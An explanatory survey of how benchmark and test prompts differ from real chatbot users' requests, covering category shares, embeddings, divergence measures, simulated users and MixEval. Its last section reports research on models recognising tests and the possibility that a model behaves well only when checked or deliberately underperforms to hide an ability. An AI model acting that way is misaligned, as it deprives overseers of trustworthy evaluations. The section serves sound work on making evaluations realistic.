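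Users also keep some requests to themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people may behave differently when they know they are part of a study. Someone who has to agree to share their data might avoid asking about a divorce, though anonymity might make the same person more willing to ask. Company studies have a similar gap. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and everyone who had opted out of training, which probably removed many of the most private requests. Researchers would have to read the excluded conversations to measure the effect.

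Demand for a task also tends to appear in chat logs only once the chatbot can do it. For example, requests involving images and other media rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image features.

Surveys can uncover some of what is missing from public chat logs. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, launched in April 2026, just over half of respondents hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. But the analysis included only people with at least five recent sessions, so it can't show what would be useful to someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

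## How can test prompts be compared with chat logs?

A chat log can contain a million conversations, too many for anyone to read, so researchers compare it with a test by reducing each prompt to something they can count or measure. They sort prompts into categories, turn them into numbers, group those numbers into clusters, or ask a judge which prompts look real. Each method discards some information, so two methods can disagree about the same two sets of prompts.

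### Sorting prompts into categories

The most direct method is to sort both sets into the same fixed list of categories and compare each category's share. People can do the sorting, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, but models now do most of it.

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared climate questions from chat logs with those in a benchmark. They built their list of topics in four steps:

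1. A model proposes one to three topics for each text.
2. Starting from the commonest topic, a program looks up topics with similar meanings, and a model merges those that amount to the same thing. This repeats until nothing more merges, which leaves less than 7% of the original topics.
3. The researchers edit the remaining topics by hand into a list of 25.
4. A model gives each text up to three topics from the list, in order of relevance.

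A model also labeled what each person wanted (such as a fact or advice) and the form of answer expected (such as a list or a paragraph). If a text has three labels, the labels count for 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Averaging each category's weights over a set of texts gives that category's share.

Liu and colleagues compare two lists of shares by cosine similarity:

cos(P, Q) = Σpᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is category i's share of users' requests and qᵢ is its share of the test. The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two sets have no category in common. If users' requests are 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% advice, and the same categories make up 20%, 30% and 50% of a test, the similarity is 0.29/0.38 = 0.76.

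Large categories dominate this measure. If three categories make up 60%, 38% and 2% of users' prompts, and 60%, 40% and 0% of a test's, the similarity is still above 0.999 even though the test omits the rarest category. The measure is therefore a poor check on coverage.

Category shares are easy to understand, and they show a tester which kinds of prompt to add. But they don't show differences within a category. If "coding" is a single category, a terse bug report counts the same as a detailed one. The results also depend on how the categories are defined, which may explain why estimates of how much of WildChat is writing differ so much.

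### Measuring distances between embeddings

A tester can compare prompts without choosing categories by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what texts mean. Each prompt often gets several hundred numbers. They work like map coordinates, placing texts with similar meanings close together, although a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two embeddings by scaling each to length 1, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. As an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, "How long do I boil an egg?" might be (0.6, 0.8) and "egg cooking time" (0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A request to fix a Python loop, at (0.8, −0.6), would have a similarity of 0 to the first question.

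A tester can then find the nearest test prompt to each user prompt. If even the nearest is far away, the test probably misses that kind of request. Finding the nearest user prompt to each test prompt shows which test prompts are unlike anything users sent. These searches check which kinds of request the test covers, but not whether it has them in the right proportions, because a single recipe question in the test can be a near match for the recipe requests of ten thousand users.

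Nearest-neighbour measures of overlap can also go wrong. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested one that counts a machine-written text as realistic if it is close enough to a human-written one. It rated text from smaller versions of GPT-2 as more human-like than text from larger ones, although the researchers believed the reverse.

### MixEval: matching benchmark questions to web queries

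MixEval uses embeddings both to build a test and to compare it with others. Ni and colleagues wanted questions that resemble what people ask but have known answers, so that grading would not depend on a model's preferences. They sampled people's questions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Ni and colleagues began by having the chatbot Vicuna pick out about 20,000 likely queries from part of the archive. GPT-4 checked these, and the team trained Vicuna on the corrected labels. The retrained model found 2 million queries in the whole archive. On the team's own test sets, it caught over 99% of real queries, and over 98% of the texts it flagged were queries. GPT-4 Turbo then removed the remaining non-queries and anything that needed images or other media.

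The questions came from 18 existing benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For each web query q, a program chose the benchmark question b with the most similar embedding:

f(q) = the b that maximizes S(q, b)

S is the similarity described above. The only other condition is a limit on the length of any passage attached to the question. The resulting test has 4,000 questions. A harder version, MixEval-Hard, has 1,000 questions that models often got wrong. The program rejected questions that would have made the harder version's mix of topics too different from MixEval's.

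The matching step always returns a question, even if nothing in the pool is close. The pool contains only questions with checkable answers, so a request for a cover letter can at best be matched with a factual question about job applications. TriviaQA, MMLU and the reading test DROP supply 65% of MixEval. The method can therefore reproduce much of the web's mix of subjects but not its mix of tasks.

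Ni and colleagues compared MixEval with other tests by mapping their queries alongside queries from chat logs. They sampled 1,000 queries from each benchmark and chat log, except the smallest benchmarks, from which they took 200 each. They then reduced the queries' embeddings to two dimensions, so that each query became a point on the map. They divided the map into 16 regions and had GPT-4 summarize 100 queries from each. Social topics were at the bottom of the map, and programming and mathematics were at the top.

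Most benchmarks covered the map less evenly than the web queries did. BoolQ and Natural Questions, which draw on Google searches, were among the closest matches to the web queries, while Arena-Hard was concentrated in the technical regions. MixEval overlapped most with the web queries, but this was almost guaranteed because a program had selected its questions for their similarity to such queries. As Ni and colleagues acknowledge, the map mainly shows topics. Two prompts on the same subject can be close together on it even if one is much harder or asks for a different kind of answer.

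Ni and colleagues also compared how benchmarks and Chatbot Arena rank models. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard, higher than for any other benchmark they examined. Matching individual questions seems to matter, because the correlation was much lower when they took the same number of questions from each benchmark as MixEval does but chose them at random.

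These correlations are good evidence that MixEval predicts Arena's ranking, but weak evidence that it represents what the public asks. Arena's users lean towards technical topics, as the map shows, so a test could match their votes while missing what other people ask. Similar topics also don't guarantee a similar ranking. BoolQ's topics overlap well with those of real queries, but its correlation with Arena is only 0.37, while GSM8K, which contains only mathematics problems, reaches 0.78.

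The web queries are an imperfect standard too. Ni and colleagues chose them because 5.4 billion people use the internet, but only some of them post questions on public pages. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email has little reason to post that request on a website.

### Clustering prompts and computing divergences

A tester can compare user prompts with test prompts without a ready-made taxonomy by clustering their embeddings together and counting what share of each set falls into each cluster. A common method, k-means, starts with k points as centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

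The next step is to measure how far apart the shares are. Let P be the users' shares and Q the test's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has two versions:

Forward: KL(P‖Q) = Σpᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Backward: KL(Q‖P) = Σqᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ)

KL divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Forward KL is large if the test misses behaviour that is common among users, and it is infinite if the test leaves out any kind of request that users make, however rare. Backward KL is large if the test often includes things users rarely do.

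The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each set with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)

It ranges from 0 bits for identical shares to 1 bit for sets with nothing in common. The table works through the earlier example.

| Kind | Users (p) | Test (q) | Average (m) | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.257 | −0.161 |
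| Writing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.161 | 0.257 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

The JS divergence is the average of the last two sums, about 0.096 bits. Forward and backward KL are both 0.397 bits, because the test simply swaps the shares of coding and advice.

Now suppose the test has 70% coding, 30% writing and no advice. Forward KL becomes infinite, backward KL falls to 0.340 bits, and JS rises only to 0.112 bits. The two tests have similar JS values, so reporting only JS would hide that one has too much advice and the other has none.

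MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), the best-known method of this kind, compares machine-written text with human text. It embeds samples of both and groups them into clusters (500 by default). It then compares the two sets' cluster shares, P and Q, with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. For each mixture, it calculates KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R), converts each value x to exp(−5x), and plots the pair as a point. The points form a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. A score of 1 means the cluster shares are identical. JS uses only the mixture with λ = ½.

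In a test on eight versions of GPT-2 text, MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.952 with people's judgements of which text seemed most human. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that JS and backward KL matched people's judgements slightly better than MAUVE's own measure when all three used clusters. They concluded that clustering explains most of MAUVE's success, so its curve may not be the reason for the high correlation.

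Pimentel and colleagues also altered human-written articles to test which changes the clusters detect. Shuffling the words, swapping the first halves of articles, and cutting articles to a third of their length all clearly raised the divergence. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed it. This insensitivity is a serious problem for comparing prompts, because hurried users often leave out such words, which benchmark writers usually include.

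Cluster divergences can also be too low because they leave out differences within clusters. The full KL divergence between two sets of texts is the divergence between their cluster shares plus the average divergence within clusters. The second part can't be negative, so the cluster figure is a minimum. Two sets with a figure near zero have similar shares of each cluster, but their prompts could still differ within every cluster.

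Short prompts are another problem for MAUVE. Pillutla and colleagues recommend texts of at least 256 tokens and warn that the score may miss differences between shorter ones. MixEval's questions, for example, average 23 tokens.

### Telling real prompts from test prompts

A tester can also ask whether anything gives the test prompts away. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea of measuring the difference between two sets by classification errors back to the 1950s and 1960s. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out a version for modern classifiers:

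1. Take equal numbers of prompts from the log and the test, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the prompts set aside.
5. Work out how likely that accuracy would be if the classifier were guessing.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, a guesser's accuracy at telling them apart should be close to 50%. With n prompts set aside for testing, the standard deviation of that accuracy is 0.5/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 prompts and 6.5 points for 60. An accuracy of 55% would therefore be strong evidence of a difference with 1,000 prompts, but weak evidence with 60.

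A classifier can detect differences that no taxonomy includes, such as typos or frequent semicolons. But trivial differences can raise its accuracy as much as important ones. If every test prompt ends with a full stop and half the users' prompts don't, accuracy can be well above 50% even if the subjects and tasks match perfectly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples classified most confidently and at the features the classifier relies on. An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the two sets of prompts are alike, because a better classifier might find a difference.

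Researchers can show people or a model judge one real text and one synthetic text and ask which is real, instead of training a classifier. A score of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. A score well below 50% means the judge can detect a difference but consistently mistakes one kind for the other. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses this method to compare synthetic safety tests with real transcripts from WildChat and Claude Code. It balances the order of the two transcripts in case the judge favours a position. It also repeats the comparison without system prompts and tool definitions, to check whether these details alone make a test look real.

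Showing a judge pairs of texts avoids a bias that affects judgements of single texts. *OSynth* (2026), which tests models on synthetic meeting transcripts, gave GPT-5.4 one transcript at a time. It reports that the judge answered "real" for all 50 real transcripts and for 41 of the 50 synthetic ones, an accuracy of 59%. Much of that result reflects the judge's tendency to answer "real".

The two formats also give different percentages for the same gap. In the three-category example, a judge who knew both sets of shares but saw only each prompt's category would be right 65% of the time on single prompts and 69.5% on pairs.

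Most judges don't know those shares, so their paired choices measure whether individual prompts are realistic, not whether the set is representative. If a test consisted of 1,000 natural-sounding recipe requests, each might look as real as the user prompt beside it. The judge would then score about 50%, even though the test matched the log very poorly. A trained classifier would quickly learn that recipes usually come from the test.

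### What a sound comparison needs

To interpret a divergence of 0.1, a tester needs to know how far apart two sets of real prompts would be. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, matched WildChat conversations with similar ones from another part of the log. The JS divergence between the two real sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, compared with at least 0.246 for coding conversations with simulated users. Chance probably explains most of the gap between the real sets. For two random samples from the same users, JS divergence in natural logarithms averages roughly k/(4n), where k is the number of clusters and n is the size of each sample. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations per sample, the average is about 0.025.

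A baseline from a single log captures only this kind of noise. Comparing logs from two services also shows how much real users vary between them. Liu and colleagues found topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 among their three sources of climate questions, so a much lower figure for a benchmark is unlikely to be ordinary variation.

The samples should be equal in size. If 90% of the prompts are real, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy by always answering "real". In clustering, the larger set has more influence over where the centres go. The samples should also be large. Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts from each source, because smaller samples tend to make MAUVE scores too favourable. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts. One solution is to draw many random samples of 500 from the log, compare each with the remaining log prompts, and see whether Arena-Hard is further from the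 log than nearly all of these samples are.

Small samples also make it easy to mistake a failure to find a difference for proof of a match. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a judge classified 60 course reviews, half of them synthetic, with 43% accuracy, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had decided in advance that equivalence required a result within 10 points of chance, and the 95% confidence interval of 32% to 56% extended below that range, so they did not claim equivalence.

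People need to check a model's labels, and overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose 5% of users' requests are about coding, and a model correctly labels 95% of coding requests and 95% of other requests. It will label 9.5% of all requests as coding, almost double the true share, and half of those labels will be wrong. Clusters need checking as well. Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions of user behaviour, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

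A result should also still hold after a reasonable change of taxonomy. In the worked example, merging coding and advice into one category makes both sets 70% coding and advice and 30% writing. The divergence drops from 0.096 bits to zero, although no prompt has changed. Mehri and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000, and their ranking of simulators barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Changing the embedding model had more effect, with correlations as low as 0.80. Rankings are generally safer to report than single scores, and Pillutla and colleagues advise using MAUVE only for relative comparisons.

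Finally, a comparison should separate topic from style. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison using only questions about atmospheric science, the benchmark's main topic. Users' questions still differed from the benchmark's in the task requested and the form of answer expected, so the choice of topics could not fully explain the differences.

Mehri and colleagues gave simulated users goals taken from real conversations. Because the topics matched, embeddings of the raw text made real and simulated users look alike. The researchers therefore had a model describe how each user behaved, including how they made requests and responded to answers, and embedded the descriptions instead. The gaps between the two groups became much larger. This approach can reveal differences in behavior that shared topics would hide, but it depends on the model describing real and simulated users equally well.

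## How do test prompts differ from what users write?

### Subject and task

Academic datasets had already proved a poor match for the requests of OpenAI's early customers. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did a similar study of ChatGPT's users in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*. Their lead author is not the Ouyang of the InstructGPT paper. They cut about 51,000 ShareGPT conversations into 94,145 pieces to fit a length limit and had GPT-4 name the subject and task of each piece. They merged the resulting 13,783 task names into broader types. For comparison, they sorted 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face by task.

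More than two-thirds of the datasets were for question answering or classification, while almost all the ShareGPT requests called for free-form text. About a fifth of the requests were for help with code, and about a fifth were for help with writing. Another 23% fell into six types that researchers had largely overlooked or had studied only in a narrower form.

| Task | Share of ShareGPT | Example |
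|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | Explain how Robert Frost uses metaphor in a poem |
| Evaluation | 4% | Score a résumé out of 100 by set rules |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Debate whether to help local or overseas charities |
| Advice | 3% | Say whether a father's threats are a cause for concern |
| Planning | 2.7% | Plan a trip from London to Nice in an electric car |
| Design | 2.5% | Suggest logos for a company |

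The two-thirds figure gives every dataset equal weight, whether it is an unused set of a hundred questions or a famous test. It also partly reflects the form of the answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT how vaccines work wants a question answered, but the reply counts as free-form text because it is several paragraphs long. In OpenAI's later records, 24% of ChatGPT messages were information-seeking, so asking questions was still a common use. The comparison is stronger evidence about planning, design and everyday advice, which few datasets covered in any form.

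Test prompts matched users' requests more closely in coding. Both often involved writing and debugging code, though users also asked for help simplifying code or choosing a design, which tests seldom included. Chat benchmarks have since moved towards open-ended requests, but they have their own skews, such as Arena-Hard's concentration on coding.

Prompts written for a dataset also leave out subjects that people raise in private. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation software on datasets of such prompts, it flagged 0.53% of user turns in OpenAssistant, 0.01% in Alpaca and almost none in Dolly, compared with about 6% in WildChat.

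Liu and colleagues found a mismatch between user questions and benchmark questions within a single subject, climate. The user questions came from WildChat (1,706), LMSYS-Chat-1M (1,331) and ClimateQ&A (3,033), a French service that answers the public's questions about climate. The benchmark, ClimaQA, has 3,083 graduate-level questions that language models generated from textbooks. Experts annotated 540 of them.

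About 60% of ClimaQA's questions ask the model to look up a fact, a share about 40 percentage points higher than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. They mostly wanted answers in paragraphs or lists, whereas ClimaQA's questions tend to call for a single value, a brief statement or a choice between options. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark is about 63 points higher than its share of users' questions. Climate policy and the energy transition, which users often asked about, are almost absent from the benchmark.

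ClimaQA is only one benchmark, and its questions are bound to favour textbook science because they were generated from science textbooks. The result therefore doesn't show that climate benchmarks in general neglect policy. But someone choosing a model to explain carbon taxes to the public could learn little from the models' ClimaQA scores.

Liu and colleagues also collected 1,023 questions that people asked each other on four Reddit climate forums. These closely resembled the chatbot questions in topic, purpose and form of answer, so the gap is unlikely to be peculiar to chatbot users.

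### Length

In coding, users write shorter prompts on average than testers do. *RealSWE* reports a mean of 1,427 characters for real requests to coding assistants, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the task descriptions in four benchmarks. The mean for real requests is surprisingly high, given that most of them contain little more than a statement of the problem. A few users who paste in long error messages or blocks of code could account for much of that length.

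The gap can be wider in search. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared 1,000 searches by visitors to Denmark's national encyclopedia with searches that GPT-5.2 wrote from its articles. Visitors' searches averaged seven words and often just named a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy). The model-written searches averaged 10 to 20 words, depending on the version. One was a request for a yes or no, with a brief justification, on whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting. Even after another model cut these searches down to keywords, they had a richer vocabulary than the visitors' searches. However, people are used to typing keywords into a search box and may write differently to a chatbot.

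In chatbot data, several of the written collections have shorter prompts than the logs. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' figures for the length of a user's message in tokens. The spread is the ± figure they report beside each mean, read here as a standard deviation.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Mean length | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 20 | 15 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33 | 70 |
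| Dolly | Employees | 110 | 261 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 70 | 143 |
| ShareGPT | Users | 94 | 626 |
| WildChat | Users | 296 | 1,609 |

Mean prompt length does not separate users from other writers. Dolly's prompts have a higher mean than those in two of the logs, probably because some of its tasks include a passage to summarize or answer questions about. The logs also differ from each other. WildChat's mean is more than four times that of LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a tester who wanted prompts of realistic length would first have to decide whose prompts to imitate.

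Alpaca's spread is smaller than its mean, while every other dataset's is at least twice its mean. Since no prompt can have fewer than zero tokens, a spread that large means that a few very long prompts pull the mean far above the length of most prompts. For example, if 99 of every 100 prompts had 135 tokens and the other had 16,000, the mean would be 294 and the spread 1,579. Those figures are close to WildChat's, yet almost every prompt in the example is less than half as long as the mean. A test made of prompts with about 296 tokens each would match WildChat's average but resemble few of its prompts.

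An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that WildChat contains much of what the written collections contain. They trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on each dataset's opening prompts, then measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant's prompts better than any copy except the one trained on OpenAssistant itself. It also came close to the best results on Alpaca and Dolly. WildChat's size probably helped, since a copy trained on more text usually predicts better. The experiment measures coverage, so it doesn't show how common Alpaca-like requests are among WildChat's users.

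### Wording

The same coding task can be worded quite differently in a benchmark and in a chat window. According to *RealSWE*, 87% of real coding requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. About half of the real requests contained a command, whereas 89% of the benchmark problems relied on statements. The benchmark problems started as reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The people reporting a fault had reason to be thorough because other programmers might read the report months later.

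To study how people phrase requests regardless of subject, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, divided the wording of 211,414 WildChat requests into four parts:

- **Request:** what the user wants done, such as "2 page summary".
- **Context:** supporting material, such as the article to summarize.
- **Role:** a part for the model to play, such as a multilingual expert.
- **Expression:** the remaining words, which could go with almost any request, such as "Can you help me to".

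The dataset, ReCCRE, is named after these parts. The researchers labelled a small sample by hand, used it to train two models, and checked the cases where the models' labels differed. After three rounds, the labels matched in 87% of cases, and the smaller model labelled the rest. The researchers left out plain questions, such as who the third US president was.

Zhu and colleagues compared these requests with requests people made to each other on Wikipedia's discussion pages and on Stack Exchange. WildChat's users used a smaller share of their words for expressions, and their expressions were less varied. Many gave bare commands, but the difference remained when the researchers looked only at requests phrased as conversation. People evidently write to a chatbot differently from how they write to a stranger, so a tester can't make prompts realistic just by making them sound like human conversation.

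ReCCRE shows that this pattern changes with experience, but it contains no test prompts, so it can't show how far tests depart from the pattern. Among 2,092 people who used WildChat's service for more than two weeks and started at least ten conversations, early messages were more often strings of bare requests, while later ones more often combined a request with context. Each person's phrasing also changed less from one message to the next over time. A test modelled on newcomers' prompts would therefore be a poor match for regular users.

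How often users write bad prompts depends on what counts as bad. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,000 English WildChat conversations into one ideal and six flawed types of user behaviour. Only 22.6% were flawed, most often because the user had left out necessary information. *RealSWE* found a much higher share of coding requests, 88%, to be bare, but it counted which details were present, and a request can omit the computing environment and still be clear enough to act on. WildChat also covers many tasks that need less explanation than a software fault.

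Testers can also keep a benchmark's questions and vary only the writing. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, did this for three tests: CoQA (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (common sense) and DS-1000 (data-science code). They proceeded as follows:

1. Take 100 descriptions of people from the billion-persona collection by Ge and colleagues.
2. Make 12 versions of each by adding a native language, an age group, a level of education, or a gender or sexual identity.
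3. Have a model rewrite each prompt as each of the 1,200 personas might phrase it.
4. Have a model check that the new text still contains everything needed for the answer, and discard it if not.
5. Compare scores on these prompts with scores on a version rewritten in Standard American English, which helps to separate the effect of style from any damage done by rewriting.

A single model's performance varied by 15% to 80% across groups of personas. Most personas lowered scores, and some styles produced low scores with all ten models tested. Models can therefore be sensitive to wording even when the content stays the same. The styles are a model's guesses about how groups such as teenagers or Spanish speakers write, so the results don't show how the models would do with actual members of those groups. Truong and colleagues say they don't claim that the styles reflect real people's writing.

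*RealSWE* started from real requests instead, and its researchers rewrote coding problems in the most common style of those requests while keeping the information the same. The effects were small and differed between models. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since the 1,200 invented personas include many extreme styles. But together the findings suggest that a casual tone alone affects coding scores less than the largest persona effects might imply.

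Model-written text also tends to be more predictable than people's. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua used another model, Qwen3-8B, to measure how predictable real Reddit comments were compared with ones written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own. The real comments covered a much wider range, including mockery of the original poster. Reddit comments aren't chatbot prompts, but a model asked to write prompts like a user's may well produce similarly predictable text.

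Real prompts can be unpredictable in their wording but still cover only a few subjects. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that users drawn at random from WildChat were not necessarily more diverse than those in recent synthetic datasets, partly because many discussed only code.

### Conduct over several turns

Testing a model over a whole conversation requires someone to reply to it. Testers often use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person who wants something done. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulated users with real people from WildChat, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. The simulated users had the same goals as the real users. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between several simulated users and the real ones.

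| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

HumanLM-opinion and UserLM-8b are small models trained to imitate people. UserLM-8b had the best result on writing, but its developers trained it on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest of the general-purpose models on both tasks.

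The simulators came fairly close to real users in what they requested and what background they supplied, but did worse on tone and on the function of each message, such as informing or confirming. In coding, Gemini's simulated users rejected proposed solutions and asked for alternatives, much as people do. They rarely reproduced real users' terse messages and blunt orders, and they added greetings, thanks and praise that real users seldom offered. A simple classifier given descriptions of users' behaviour could tell simulated users from real ones with at least 90.9% accuracy.

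Topic is unlikely to explain the gap, because the goals were shared, but some of the difference between 0.028 and 0.246 may come from the assistant. The people in WildChat were talking to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated users were talking to a much newer Qwen model, and someone whose chatbot keeps making mistakes has more cause to be curt. The comparison between real users doesn't have this problem, because both groups used WildChat's service.

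*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares real and model-written messages within the same conversations. The researchers took real WildChat conversations, hid only the user's last message, and asked GPT-5 to write the message most likely to come next. A model judge then rated how much each message sounded like a user's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 998 pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and GPT-5's averaged 2.94. The gap was widest in how the messages paced their information. A model is an imperfect judge of how users sound, but the result suggests that real and model-written messages differ even when the earlier conversation is identical.

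Using several simulators helps only a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence from real users fell to 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing. They also found that many simulators behave alike, with a divergence below 0.10 for 30% of the pairs they compared, so two simulators that agree on a result may share the same unrealistic habits. Assistant training may be one source of these habits, since a small Qwen model in a preliminary test on writing was closer to real users before that training than after it.

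*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and simulators talk to the same customer service agent. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. Among the people, 29% of turns were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o, one of the simulators. People also tended to reveal information gradually, while simulators often gave names, email addresses and order numbers all at once.

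The simulators' habits probably make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. But Zhou and colleagues' volunteers were acting too, with no flight to change and no money at stake. Real customers might be more impatient, which would make the simulators look even less realistic.

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably work. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

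Simulated users also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out 18 shopping tasks with an agent. They grouped the tasks by the agent's success rate with a simulated user, then measured the average gap between that rate and its success rate with people. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranged from 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers to 18.9 for both African American Vernacular English speakers and Indian participants.

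Part of each gap may be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues chose and grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, so a task with no successes may have failed all five by chance. But all the groups of speakers drew on the same tasks, so this is unlikely to explain why the gap was so much larger for one American dialect than for another.

Tests that replay or simulate single conversations, however accurately, miss what users do across several. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* traced edited story prompts in WildChat back to the earlier prompts they came from. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation. A user who dislikes a story often starts a new chat with a changed prompt instead of complaining in the same one. Researchers who study a log one conversation at a time can miss this too.

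### When a model can recognize a test

If a model can tell a test from real use, it might behave differently in the two, which would make its score a poor guide to real use. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, misbehave because it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive people, because a model has less obvious reason to change its answer to something like a recipe question.

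In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognize tests. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including conversations with chatbots and coding agents. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about its origin, such as whether the person seemed to be solving an actual problem. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

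The researchers summarized the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models, so this problem may grow as models improve.

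These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked directly. While doing a task, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might notice and carry on as usual. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on recognition, provided the models answer honestly. As evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, they cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognition.

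Prompts provide some of the clues that a conversation is a test. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) lists signs that a prompt did not come from a real person, such as reading like an exam question or covering every side of a topic evenly. Real messages more often have typos, missing context or a personal detail such as "my dad thinks...". But the transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* also contained a model's replies, and these affected the results. In a separate comparison of real conversations, which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores, and Claude's conversations were more likely to pass as real. So a high recognition rate for a test doesn't prove that its prompts are the cause.

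Models may suspect a test even when they are told that they are in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the wording of the prompts made the models suspicious.

Simulated conversations can be easy to tell from real ones. In Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misconduct in models, one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the setting. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports how often four models picked a Petri audit as more realistic than a real conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%, compared with 50% if they could not tell the difference. Having the auditor draft four versions of each action and revise them using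 criticism from the model under test raised the figures to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%.

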